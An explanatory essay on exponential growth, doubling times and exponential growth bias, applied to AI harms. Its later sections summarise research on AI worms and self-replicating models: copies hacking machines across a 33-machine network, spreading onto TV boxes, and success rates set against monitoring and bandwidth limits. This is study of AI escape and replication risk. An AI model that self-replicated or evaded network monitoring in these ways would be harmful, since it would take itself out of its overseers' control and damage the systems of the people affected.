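# Exponential growth and the late visibility of AI-driven harm

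## Self-amplifying harm and the arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each equal interval of time. Money at compound interest grows this way, as do bacteria with enough room and food, and many epidemics in their first weeks. Some harms also grow this way. A computer worm, software that copies itself from one machine to another, spreads faster once it has infected many machines, because each of them infects others. An AI system able to make working copies of itself would share that property.

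A *self-amplifying harm* grows faster the more of it there is. For most of the time it is growing, it is tiny compared with its final size, and people may notice it only when a few doublings remain. The same arithmetic applies to a virus, a tumour or a bank account.

### Harm that feeds on itself and harm that only adds up

Exponential growth comes from a positive feedback loop, a chain of causes in which an increase in one element causes a further increase in the same element. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the first chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, illustrates this with a miser. If he hides $10 under his mattress every year, the hoard grows by $10 a year however large it already is. If he instead invests $100 at 7 per cent, he earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and more than $8 in the third, because the interest also earns interest.

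Accumulating harm grows with the number of harmful acts, and the harm already done does not speed it up. It can still become severe. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people used to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. One image does not produce the next, except to the extent that users imitate one another. Each image alone might rate a severity of 2 or 3, but the millions together reach 4 or 5.

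Other harm happens in a single step, as when a control system opens the wrong valve. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly contrasts one decisive catastrophe with a gradual build-up of smaller risks that eventually pass critical thresholds, though neither requires a feedback loop.

One way to tell the types apart is to imagine removing half of the existing harm. If new cases would then arrive more slowly, the harm is self-amplifying. Halving a bank balance also halves next year's interest, while a hoard under the mattress still grows by $10 next year even if half of it is taken away. An accelerating count of cases does not by itself show that harm is self-amplifying, because the number of people using the system may be rising for unrelated reasons.

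The literature on AI risk does not always separate risk that develops through repetition from risk that develops through feedback. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use "accumulative" for both. They have a good reason to group them, because both are hard to see. There may be no single event to point to, other causes affect the same people, and gradual change is difficult to measure. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists feedback loops, in which initial harms reinforce themselves, separately from harms that are minor individually but severe when replicated across a population.

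A harm that starts as linear can also become self-amplifying. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes the misuse of AI for biological and similar weapons as a "linear" risk because the path from the malicious actor to the harm is direct. That seems right until the weapon is released. A contagious pathogen would then spread by self-amplification, and the arithmetic of doubling would apply.

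### Doubling time and growth rate

The *doubling time*, T, is the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. If a harm starts with N0 cases, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

The same growth can also be written with a *growth rate*, r, the proportional increase per unit of time, reckoned at each instant. The formula is then N(t) = N0 × e^(rt), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. After one doubling time the factor e^(rT) must equal 2, which gives

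r = ln 2 / T, or about 0.693 / T

The physicist Albert Bartlett thought every American should learn a shortcut for calculating doubling time. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives the doubling time as 70 divided by the percentage growth per period, so something growing at 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years. The 70 is 100 × ln 2, rounded up. The shortcut is accurate only for small percentages. A harm that doubles daily grows by 100 per cent a day, but the shortcut would give it a doubling time of 0.7 days. Its continuous growth rate, r, is 0.693 per day.

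The time that a harm needs to grow by any factor k follows from the first formula:

time = T × log2(k)

Here log2(k) is the number of doublings in a k-fold increase. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doubling times, a hundredfold about 6.6 and a thousandfold almost exactly 10. The starting size does not appear in the formula, so going from one case to a thousand takes as long as going from a thousand to a million, although the first thousand may pass without comment.

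Exponential growth can be slow. Hewitt (2020), in *Exponential Growth and Doubling Time*, complains that people use "exponential" to mean "fast", when a savings account earning 0.5 per cent a year grows exponentially and takes 140 years to double. But small differences in doubling time can greatly change the outcome over a fixed period. Hewitt put the doubling time of COVID-19 cases in some cities at three or four days. Over 30 days, a doubling time of four days multiplies cases by about 181, and one of three days multiplies them by 1,024.

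### The bottle

Bartlett's best-known illustration, from his paper about oil and coal, is a bottle of bacteria. By 1998 he had given the accompanying talk, *Arithmetic, Population, and Energy*, more than 1,260 times. In the illustration, a bottle contains one bacterium at 11:00. The bacteria double every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59, a quarter full at 11:58, and only 1/32 full at 11:55. Bartlett asked his readers to imagine being a bacterium at 11:55, with about 97 per cent of the bottle still empty, and to say whether they would notice a problem.

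Bartlett had met this attitude in a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, whose writer argued that population growth was not a problem in the valley because it had 15 times as much open land as developed land. Bartlett replied that a valley 1/16 full is at four minutes to noon, which means it is four doublings from full.

The less-discussed second half of the story matters more for anyone who has to respond to a growing harm. At 11:59 the bacteria find three more bottles, which quadruples their space. The new bottles are full at 12:02. Because log2(4) is 2, quadrupling any fixed limit delays reaching it by exactly two doubling times, whether the limit is space, hospital beds or the number of infected machines a security team can clean up.

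Tumours behave roughly like the bottle in the thought experiment. Murakami and Matsubara (2017), in *Chronology of gastrointestinal cancer*, estimate that a single cell must double about 30 times to become a tumour one centimetre across, the size at which X-rays and CT scans can find it. Ten more doublings bring it to ten centimetres, often with spread to other organs and possibly death. So three quarters of the doublings happen before the tumour can be detected. If the doubling time is a constant 100 days, the first 30 doublings take more than eight years and the last ten take 1,000 days.

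Treating T as constant is a simplification. The doubling times in the studies of stomach cancer that Murakami and Matsubara reviewed ranged from 54 to 3,462 days. They also point out that, calculated from the speed of cell division alone, a tumour would grow from one centimetre to ten in one to three months. Doctors observe far slower growth because many of the cells die, so T has to describe net growth, after losses.

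Exponential growth in a harm takes people by surprise only when the harm leaves few signs while it is small. *The Limits to Growth*, in the chapter after the one on exponential growth, uses the example of farmland. It argues that society would not be caught unawares when the land ran out, because high food prices and hunger would appear long before. In the same way, a harm that causes visible damage at 3 per cent of its limit gives warning at that point.

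### Twenty doublings, day by day

Suppose that a harm starts with one case and doubles every day for 20 days. The total is then 2^20, or 1,048,576 cases.

| Day | Cases | Share of the final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 13.4 | about 10,500 | 1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 25% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

The harm passes 1,000 cases on day 10, halfway through the period, when it is at a thousandth of its final size. It reaches 1 per cent on day 13.4, and the remaining 99 per cent arrives in the next 6.6 days, which is log2(100) doubling times. The last day brings 524,288 new cases, which is half the total and one more than the new cases from all the earlier days combined. Bartlett noted the same pattern in the old story of the chessboard, where each square holds twice as many grains of wheat as the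 square before, and so one grain more than all the previous squares combined.

An accumulating harm that reached the same total in the same 20 days would add about 52,400 cases every day. It would pass 1,000 cases within the first half hour and reach 1 per cent of the total in under five hours, so anyone watching would have nearly the whole 20 days to act. A single-step harm would leave no such time, because all the cases would come at once.

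Why does the doubling harm look sudden, if nothing about its growth ever changed? Draw it on an ordinary chart ten centimetres high. On day 10 the line is a tenth of a millimetre above the axis, thinner than a pencil stroke. On day 13.4 it is one millimetre up. On day 19 it is at five centimetres, and a day later at the top of the page. The eye finds a bend somewhere around day 15 or 16 and looks for an event that caused it, but there was none. Had someone drawn the chart on day 10, with 1,024 cases at the top, it would have had the same bend around day 5 or 6. The bend comes from the scale of the chart. What stays constant is the proportion by which the harm grows each day, while people mostly see and feel the number of new cases, and that number doubles daily. (Errors of intuition make things worse, but the effect does not depend on them.)

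A logarithmic scale removes the bend. On such a scale each equal step upwards stands for multiplication by the same factor, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives

log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. The harm climbs one doubling a day from the first day to the last, and on day 10 it is exactly halfway up the chart. Students who do SERC's *Bacteria in a Flask*, a spreadsheet exercise on the growth of bacteria, find that they need the logarithmic scale to see any change at all while the numbers are small.

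The straight line is also a test of whether growth is exponential, and real outbreaks often fail it. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, describe early growth with the equation C′ = r × C^p, where C is the number of cases so far, C′ is the rate at which new ones arrive, and p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 0, harm accumulates at a constant rate, however many cases there already are. At p = 1, growth is exponential. In between, growth is still self-amplifying but slower than exponential, and its curve bends downwards on the logarithmic chart. Estimates of p were above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco and a 1905 plague epidemic in Bombay. For Ebola in the districts of West Africa, the average was about 0.6, with some districts close to 1 and others near 0.1.

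Small departures of p from 1 change the case count a good deal. With one initial case and r = 0.4 per day, values that Chowell and Viboud used in their simulations, the equation gives about 163,000 cases after 30 days if p is 1 and about 18,000 if p is 0.96. Showing that a harm has a constant doubling time therefore requires measuring its growth, not just identifying a feedback loop.

### The S-curve

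Even truly exponential growth ends, because a harm runs out of machines to infect or people to reach. The usual result is an *S-curve*: growth that starts out exponential and levels off as it runs out of targets or resources. The standard version, the logistic curve, follows the equation

N′ = r × N × (1 − N/M)

in which N′ is the rate of growth and M is the ceiling. While N is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. At 1 per cent of the ceiling the brake takes off only a hundredth of the growth rate. At half the ceiling it takes off half, and from then on fewer new cases arrive each day.

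The early part of the curve contains almost no information about M, the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a family of S-curves that are purely exponential until they reach half of their ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at the start, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements from that stretch could not distinguish them. In a more realistic simulation, two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods followed much the same path for 18 days and then diverged strongly.

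Assuming that growth is logistic does not tell a forecaster where it will level off. Three exact values would in principle fix a logistic curve, but real counts contain noise, and *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data stop at the middle of the growth. The estimates also tend to be too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, and they advise treating them as lower bounds in most cases. On day 10 of the 20-day example, that tendency would suggest a final total of about 2,000 cases. They also cite a July 2020 forecast of 14.12 million eventual COVID-19 infections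 worldwide. A little over a year later, the count was at least ten times as high.

Early data can supply the growth rate, but the limit on total cases has to come from outside knowledge, such as the number of machines with a given weakness or the size of a population. This is a reason to doubt both alarm and reassurance, because a small harm that doubles daily may stop at 2,000 cases or at a million, and the first ten days look the same either way.

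The final size of the harm is therefore a poor thing for responders to wait for. Two other points on the curve matter more, the first at which an observer can distinguish the growth from everything else going on and the last at which a response can still reverse it. The formulas alone do not determine either point.

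## How people misjudge exponential growth

People who see the start of an exponentially growing series tend to continue it as if it were closer to a straight line, an error that psychologists and economists call *exponential growth bias*. For example, someone who sees a count go from 8 to 16 to 32 might expect 48 next, because they add the last increase again. But the count doubles each time, so the next value is 64, and their guess is a quarter too low. Ten steps after 32, the same method gives 192 instead of 32,768.

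Exponential growth bias is an error of judgment: people have all the numbers they need and still extrapolate wrongly. Predicting where an S-curve will level off is a different problem, because early counts do not show it. Better monitoring does little for people who misread the counts they already have.

### The first experiments

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias. They gave people the beginning of an exponential series and asked them to continue it. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of participants guessed less than half the correct value, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

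Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that showing people a longer series did not improve their guesses. They also describe a simple model that had fitted the earlier guesses. If each step multiplies the series by e^r, people continue it roughly as if the factor were e^(βr), with β typically below 0.2. Their guesses still grow exponentially, but far too slowly. A β of 0.2 makes the perceived doubling time five times as long as the real one, so a harm that doubles every day would seem to double every five days. Starting from one case, a person would expect 16 cases after 20 days, when there would be more than a million.

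### Loans and savings

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 to test whether the bias matters outside the laboratory. The surveys asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought something for $1,000 and paid in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. About 98 per cent gave too low a rate. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may call that 20 per cent, but the true rate is about 35 per cent a year because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between them.

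But the survey question measures the bias only indirectly. In the example, most of the error comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, add that the survey had only one such question, respondents were not paid for a right answer, and answering took several steps of arithmetic.

Their own experiment was more direct. They put ten questions to 569 members of an American panel recruited to represent the population, and paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Participants had a week and could use any tool they liked, including a calculator or a friend. One question asked how much $100 would be worth after 20 periods of growth at 10 per cent. From the answers, Levy and Tasoff calculated a score, α, for each person. In their model, someone with a score of α believes that one dollar growing at a rate i for n periods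 will become

(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α) × i × n

This is the correct compound-interest formula at α = 1 and simple interest, which grows in a straight line, at α = 0. The $100 grows to $673. A person with α = 0 would estimate $300, and one with α = 0.55, which is near the median, would estimate about $380.

A third of the participants had a score of exactly zero, and only 4 per cent were fully correct. Education made no difference. Yet about three-quarters could calculate interest for a single period, so most understood what an interest rate was and went wrong only when the interest compounded. This is also evidence against the 1975 model, which predicts an error after one step.

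The bias is fairly harmless when growth is slow. At 5 per cent growth over 20 periods, someone who ignores compounding entirely (α = 0) guesses only 25 per cent too low. The errors would be much larger if the same scores carried over to a harm that starts with one case and doubles daily, reaching 1,048,576 cases after 20 days. By the formula, someone with α = 0 would expect 21 cases, someone with α = 0.55 about 6,400, and someone with α = 0.9 about 376,000.

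People with accurate scores had accumulated 55 to 90 per cent more assets than fully biased people with similar incomes and backgrounds. This is a correlation among 296 people, and Levy and Tasoff accept that experience with money might improve people's scores, rather than accuracy helping them build wealth.

Biased people might be expected to look for help, but many do not know that they need it. In a later laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that participants overrated both their answers and their ability to get them right with a spreadsheet. In the panel study, the 6 per cent who reported using an online calculator had a median score of 0.96, against 0.56 for the rest. (They may, of course, have been better at such problems to begin with.)

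### Guessing coronavirus cases

In March 2020, people could follow a real case of exponential growth in the news every day. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with American participants in the second half of that month.

In the first study, people estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. Participants may not have known the figures, so this study alone cannot separate bias from ignorance. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, so what people had heard about the virus probably mattered too.

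The third study is better evidence. All participants received the current number of cases and its doubling time, three days, and then predicted the number 15 days ahead. That is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. The control group answered directly. The other group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173 per cent higher, or about 2.7 times the control group's. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from how they used it.

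The people who went step by step also expressed more support for social distancing and a lockdown. In the second study, a three-sentence warning about the mistake had also raised support for distancing. If the instructions had no effect, differences this large would turn up by chance about once in 40 or 50 studies, so the evidence is moderate. Lammers and colleagues asked people what they supported but did not measure whether they stayed at home.

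### Doubling times instead of percentages

The way a growth rate is presented can make the bias worse. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised its loans at 1 per cent a day. A borrower who simply adds up the daily interest would expect a debt to reach 4.65 times its original size in a year, but with compounding it reaches almost 38 times.

Better presentation can also reduce the error. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested this on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 infections. Some learned that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, and others that they were doubling every three days, which is practically the same rate. Hand-washing and distancing would slow the growth to 9 per cent a day, or a doubling every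 eight days. Some students estimated numbers of cases and others numbers of days, all without a calculator.

| Question | Correct answer | Median guess, given a percentage | Median guess, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | about 1 million | 15,000 (90% guessed too low) | 256,000 (67% too low) |
| Days until 1 million cases without measures | 30 | 30 (42% too long) | 30 (21% too long) |
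| Cases avoided in 30 days by the measures | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94% too low) | 82,000 (87% too low) |
| Days gained by the measures | about 50 | 60 (44% too low) | 50 (36% too low) |

The doubling time probably helps because people can count the doublings, whereas they have no obvious shortcut for a growth rate of 26 per cent. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and doubling 974 ten times gives nearly a million.

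Asking people when cases would reach a given number, rather than how many there would be, helped even more. Part of that improvement is only apparent, because when cases double every three days, a guess that is off by five days is the same as a threefold error in the number of cases. But fewer people erred in the biased direction, which a change of units cannot explain. For anyone responding to a growing harm, "a million cases in 30 days, or in 80 if we act now" is also more useful than two percentages.

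Students who knew that other people underestimate exponential growth still drastically underestimated it themselves. They found the benefit of slowing the growth harder to see than the growth itself. When given percentages, the median student thought measures to slow the growth would prevent fewer than one in a hundred of the cases they would actually prevent.

An older remedy is to report the inverse of the growing quantity. A security team could, for example, report the number of machines per infection, which falls as the infection spreads. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people did considerably better with a decreasing series, but only about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers got it right.

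### Charts

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether logarithmic charts, which show exponential growth as a straight line, help people judge it. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed people COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Those who saw the logarithmic scale understood the course of the pandemic less well, made worse predictions, and preferred different policies.

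Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found the opposite for prediction. They had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves. Both a logarithmic scale and mathematical knowledge reduced the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), with 122 participants, predictions from logarithmic charts also came close to the target when growth was around 31 per cent per step, while linear charts produced the largest underestimates.

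The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. People are good at extending a trend on a logarithmic chart, which only requires continuing a straight line. To understand what the chart means for the number of deaths, they must also convert heights on the page back to numbers. If so, an analyst tracking an outbreak should use the logarithmic chart but give the public a linear one with the doubling time written next to it.

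Choosing a logarithmic or a linear chart does not necessarily change what people want done. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (2020) found no difference in support for confinement. A graph may also add little for people who already have other tools. Levy and Tasoff gave some participants a chart they could have read several of the answers from, but it did not improve their scores.

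### A forecast of AI hacking

Forecasts about AI can seem to show the same bias. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) between July 2025 and January 2026. One question was when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop the rare kind of attack code behind the most damaging worms of 2017. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029.

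During the survey, AI models were good at finding weaknesses in software but poor at turning them into working attacks. They then became much better with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. When they published, they did not think AI had already met their criterion, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that AI would meet it if such a version were freely available.

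Exponential growth bias would produce forecasts that soon look too late, but such forecasts are only weak evidence of the bias. The respondents gave a date, and nobody knows what data series, if any, they had in mind. If the ability to write attacks jumped with a single model, someone who understood compounding perfectly could also have missed it. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and neither 2029 nor 2031 has arrived. A real test would give forecasters a measured series of AI capabilities, ask them to continue it, and count both the forecasts that were too high and those that were too low.

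### Extending the curve too far

People who have learned about exponential growth can make the opposite mistake and overestimate it, by continuing the curve past the point where growth slows. One projection for Ebola badly overshot the real epidemic. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) suggests that a logistic curve may be the better model for the long run.

The experiments on bias provide little evidence of how often people expect exponential growth to last too long, because nearly all of them define the right answer as continued exponential growth. A participant who extended every curve forever would get full marks. In the Swiss experiment, students who were told that cases doubled every eight days did overestimate the number after 30 days, with a median answer of 15,000 when the correct figure was 13,105. But that was a small arithmetic error, unrelated to how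 long they expected growth to last.

Correcting people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth can lead them to overestimate it instead. In their second study, Lammers and colleagues told participants that the number of American patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population of about 330 million in early May. The warning was good advice for forecasting a few days ahead, but to forecast six weeks ahead, people also needed to know how many others the virus could still infect and how much distancing would slow it.

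## Which AI harms grow exponentially and which do not

For AI harms, too, forecasters need to ask how many targets remain and what slows the spread. A doubling time is useful only if the harm grows exponentially, and in a detailed 2026 experiment, the spread of an AI system was closer to linear than exponential.

### What exponential growth requires

A harm grows exponentially only if each case causes more than one new case on average, plenty of targets remain, and the cases do not compete for a limited resource.

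In epidemiology, the *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose that each infected computer attacks 20 others before someone cleans it. If 10 per cent of the attacks succeed, R is 2, and each generation of infections is twice as large as the last. If only 4 per cent succeed, R is 0.8, and the outbreak dies out even though infections still cause new ones. One infection leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and the whole chain adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five infections.

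The doubling time also depends on how long a generation takes. If that time is G, and each generation replaces the one before, then

T = G × ln 2 / ln R

A harm with an R of 2 doubles every generation. One with an R of 1.2 takes 3.8 generations to double, so a harm that has only just become self-sustaining grows slowly at first.

A worm's R falls as it runs out of targets. Once half of the vulnerable computers are infected, about half of the worm's attacks hit machines that already have it, so an R that started at 2 has fallen to 1.

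A shared resource can slow the harm much earlier. Suppose that all copies of the harm that doubles every day for 20 days depend on one pool of computing power, which can support only ten new infections a day. The total still goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 through day 4, so nobody counting infections could tell this harm from the unlimited one before day 5. It then grows by ten a day, to 26, 36, 46, and reaches 176 on day 20 instead of 1,048,576.

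### A worm on 33 machines

An *AI worm* is software that spreads itself from one machine to the next, using an AI model to work out how. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that generates an attack for each machine it targets, and measured how far it spread.

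The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They did this 15 times, each time for seven days without human help. On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and started functioning copies of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies for 5.1 generations on average, and for seven in the longest chains, so the feedback loop exists, at least in a laboratory.

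But Guan and colleagues describe the growth as "initially linear", then slowing as the worm ran short of machines and reached harder ones. A linear start means 15 copies infected new machines about as fast as a few copies had.

Any two points on a rising curve will give a doubling time, even if the growth isn't exponential. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Going from one machine to 17 takes about four doublings, so T would be 1.2 days. At that rate, the worm would have infected more than 50 machines by day 7, but the network had only 33. The calculation also gets the early days wrong. It puts the worm on about four machines after two and a half days, when steady linear growth would have put it on eight.

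The small network is one reason not to trust the shape of the curve. A worm that starts on one machine can double only five times before it has infected all 33. On a logistic curve, growth is already 30 per cent below its exponential rate when ten machines are infected, so even truly exponential spread would have been visible for only two or three doublings.

The experiment also fixed the worm's computing power. An AI worm needs GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and in the wild it would gain more by capturing machines that have them. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they served all the copies from a shared pool, which let each run make about ten requests to the model at a time. Capturing one of the five machines that stood in for GPU machines added copies to the run but no computing power. A limit like this can turn exponential growth into linear growth.

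That is probably not the whole explanation, though, because growth was linear from the beginning, when only a few copies were running and ten simultaneous requests should have been enough. The pool also gave the worm a head start, since it provided about as much computing power as the worm would have had after capturing several GPU machines. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their times too short.

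An unrestricted worm also might not gain computing power as fast as it gained machines. Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. In a separate test where the worm already had full access to the GPU machines, it set up a working model in 22 of 32 attempts.

The targets differed greatly in difficulty. The worm took control of one machine in all 15 attempts, but of another in only 1 of 54. It takes the easy machines early, and the curve flattens because the remaining ones are difficult. The published curve also averages 15 runs. If rapid growth began at different times in different runs, the average would rise more evenly than any single run.

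All of these features except the head start could hide exponential growth. Other features made the worm spread faster than it would in a real company. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or any other active defence. In a real network the worm would spend time on machines it could not enter, and its R might be below 1.

The experiment also has biases in the other direction. Guan and colleagues gave the worm no means of hiding, and they used a 2025 model that fits on a single GPU and succeeded in only 44 per cent of its attempts to take control. Nobody knows how large each effect is, so nobody can correct the curve to recover a doubling time.

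An accident in one run shows how easily the pace can change. The researchers had mistakenly included a file of the network's administrator passwords in the worm. Once the copies found it, they spread rapidly because they no longer had to make the hundreds of model calls that each machine usually required. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had missed, which set off a second surge. They left this run out of their results. A growth rate from the other runs would have been useless for predicting how the worm spread in this one.

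### Cheap devices and a doubling time of days

Small AI models may soon be able to spread across cheap connected devices, such as TV boxes and smart ovens, according to the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The number of infected devices might double within days, and nobody would be able to shut the spread down from a central point.

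The doubling time is a projection, and the experiments behind the study tested separate parts of the process. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one experiment the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across 15 TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, and none had enough memory for the whole model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, a figure that *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) takes from the study. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

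To test how a worm could spread, the researchers put one on one of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. Its task was to reach the others and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not carry them out in sequence.

Going from one device to eight takes three doublings, which is even fewer than in the 33-machine network. The hardware test does make a doubling time of days plausible. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If the model needed to write 50,000 tokens to capture and set up the next device, that would take about a day and a half. But 50,000 is an invented figure, and a model split across 15 boxes would need 15 more before a second copy could run.

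The growth rate might also change from one generation to the next. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A worm that improved this way would grow faster than exponentially for a while.

The tests were easier than real conditions because the researchers removed some security steps, as Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes. In the spreading test, the target devices required no password, and Zhou and Freeman accept that this makes the results an upper bound. They add that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

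Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, was much harsher. According to Nolan, Kurtzer thought Anthropic had set up the test to succeed and had still not backed up its headline. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the targets were open.

The instructions matter less than he suggests. They are a good reason not to conclude that a model would start spreading on its own initiative, but a criminal could give the same instructions, and the growth would then be the same. The open targets are a much better objection. Both the number of targets and whether R is above 1 depend on how many devices are that easy to enter, and a test in which every device is open cannot measure that.

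His remark about the headline is also largely right. The headline result is about small models, but the model that completed the whole process was not one of them. Zhou and Freeman close this gap by forecasting that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The doubling time therefore depends on a replicator that the study did not build.

### Copies that make copies

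*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by the research organisation Palisade, gives success rates that can be compared with the threshold of R = 1. In each attempt, an AI model had to break into another computer and set up a working copy of itself there. Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, depending on the weakness in the target. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent. Successful copies could then attack new targets.

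If each copy made a single attempt, R would be at most 0.33 and the chain would soon end. For the chain to continue, each copy would need to make slightly more than three attempts on average at a 33 per cent success rate, or about 17 at 6 per cent. Whether a copy could make that many would depend on how quickly someone noticed and removed it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 81 per cent, but it was installing copies of Qwen, not of itself. That figure therefore applies only to the first round of copying, and later rounds depend on how well Qwen does.

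Critics doubt that even these rates would hold outside the laboratory. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a far less frightening result in a company with even moderate monitoring. Monitoring would lower R by blocking some copying attempts and leaving each copy less time to make another.

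Copying a large AI model across a monitored network would also create a lot of suspicious traffic, according to experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, because the files can be hundreds of gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 122 billion parameters takes up 244 gigabytes. On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, one copy would take almost five and a half hours, and several copies sharing the connection would slow one another down.

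The objection is weaker for small models. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes, which the same connection could transfer in about 17 minutes. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, machines without a GPU don't need a copy of the model, because they send their questions to a machine that runs it. So file size seriously limits the spread of the most capable models but only modestly limits the spread of small ones.

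### The Grok image surge

AI harm can also spread because people adopt a tool, without any software copying itself. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, for example, people used Grok to make non-consensual images. At the peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, making a million images would take a little over six days.

The surge may have been a single jump followed by a plateau. People learn that a tool will do something, those who want it start using it, and output jumps to a level that depends on how many of them there are. Output then stays near that level until the company restricts the tool or users lose interest. Alternatively, the surge may have been contagious, with each image leading other people to make their own.

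The peak rate is consistent with either contagious growth or a single jump in use. Output that began at one image an hour and doubled every day would reach 6,700 an hour in less than 13 days, but a crowd that arrived all at once could produce the same peak on the first day. Hourly counts from before the peak would help to distinguish the two, because on a logarithmic chart contagious growth would appear as a steady slope and a single jump as a near-vertical rise followed by a flat line. Counts of new users would also help, since a contagious surge needs a growing supply of them.

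Some imitation is likely, but it need not produce exponential growth. If each image led to an average of 0.5 more, the total would be twice what it would have been without imitation. With an average of 0.9 more, it would be ten times as large. Even that surge would depend on people who came to the tool for other reasons, because R would still be below 1.

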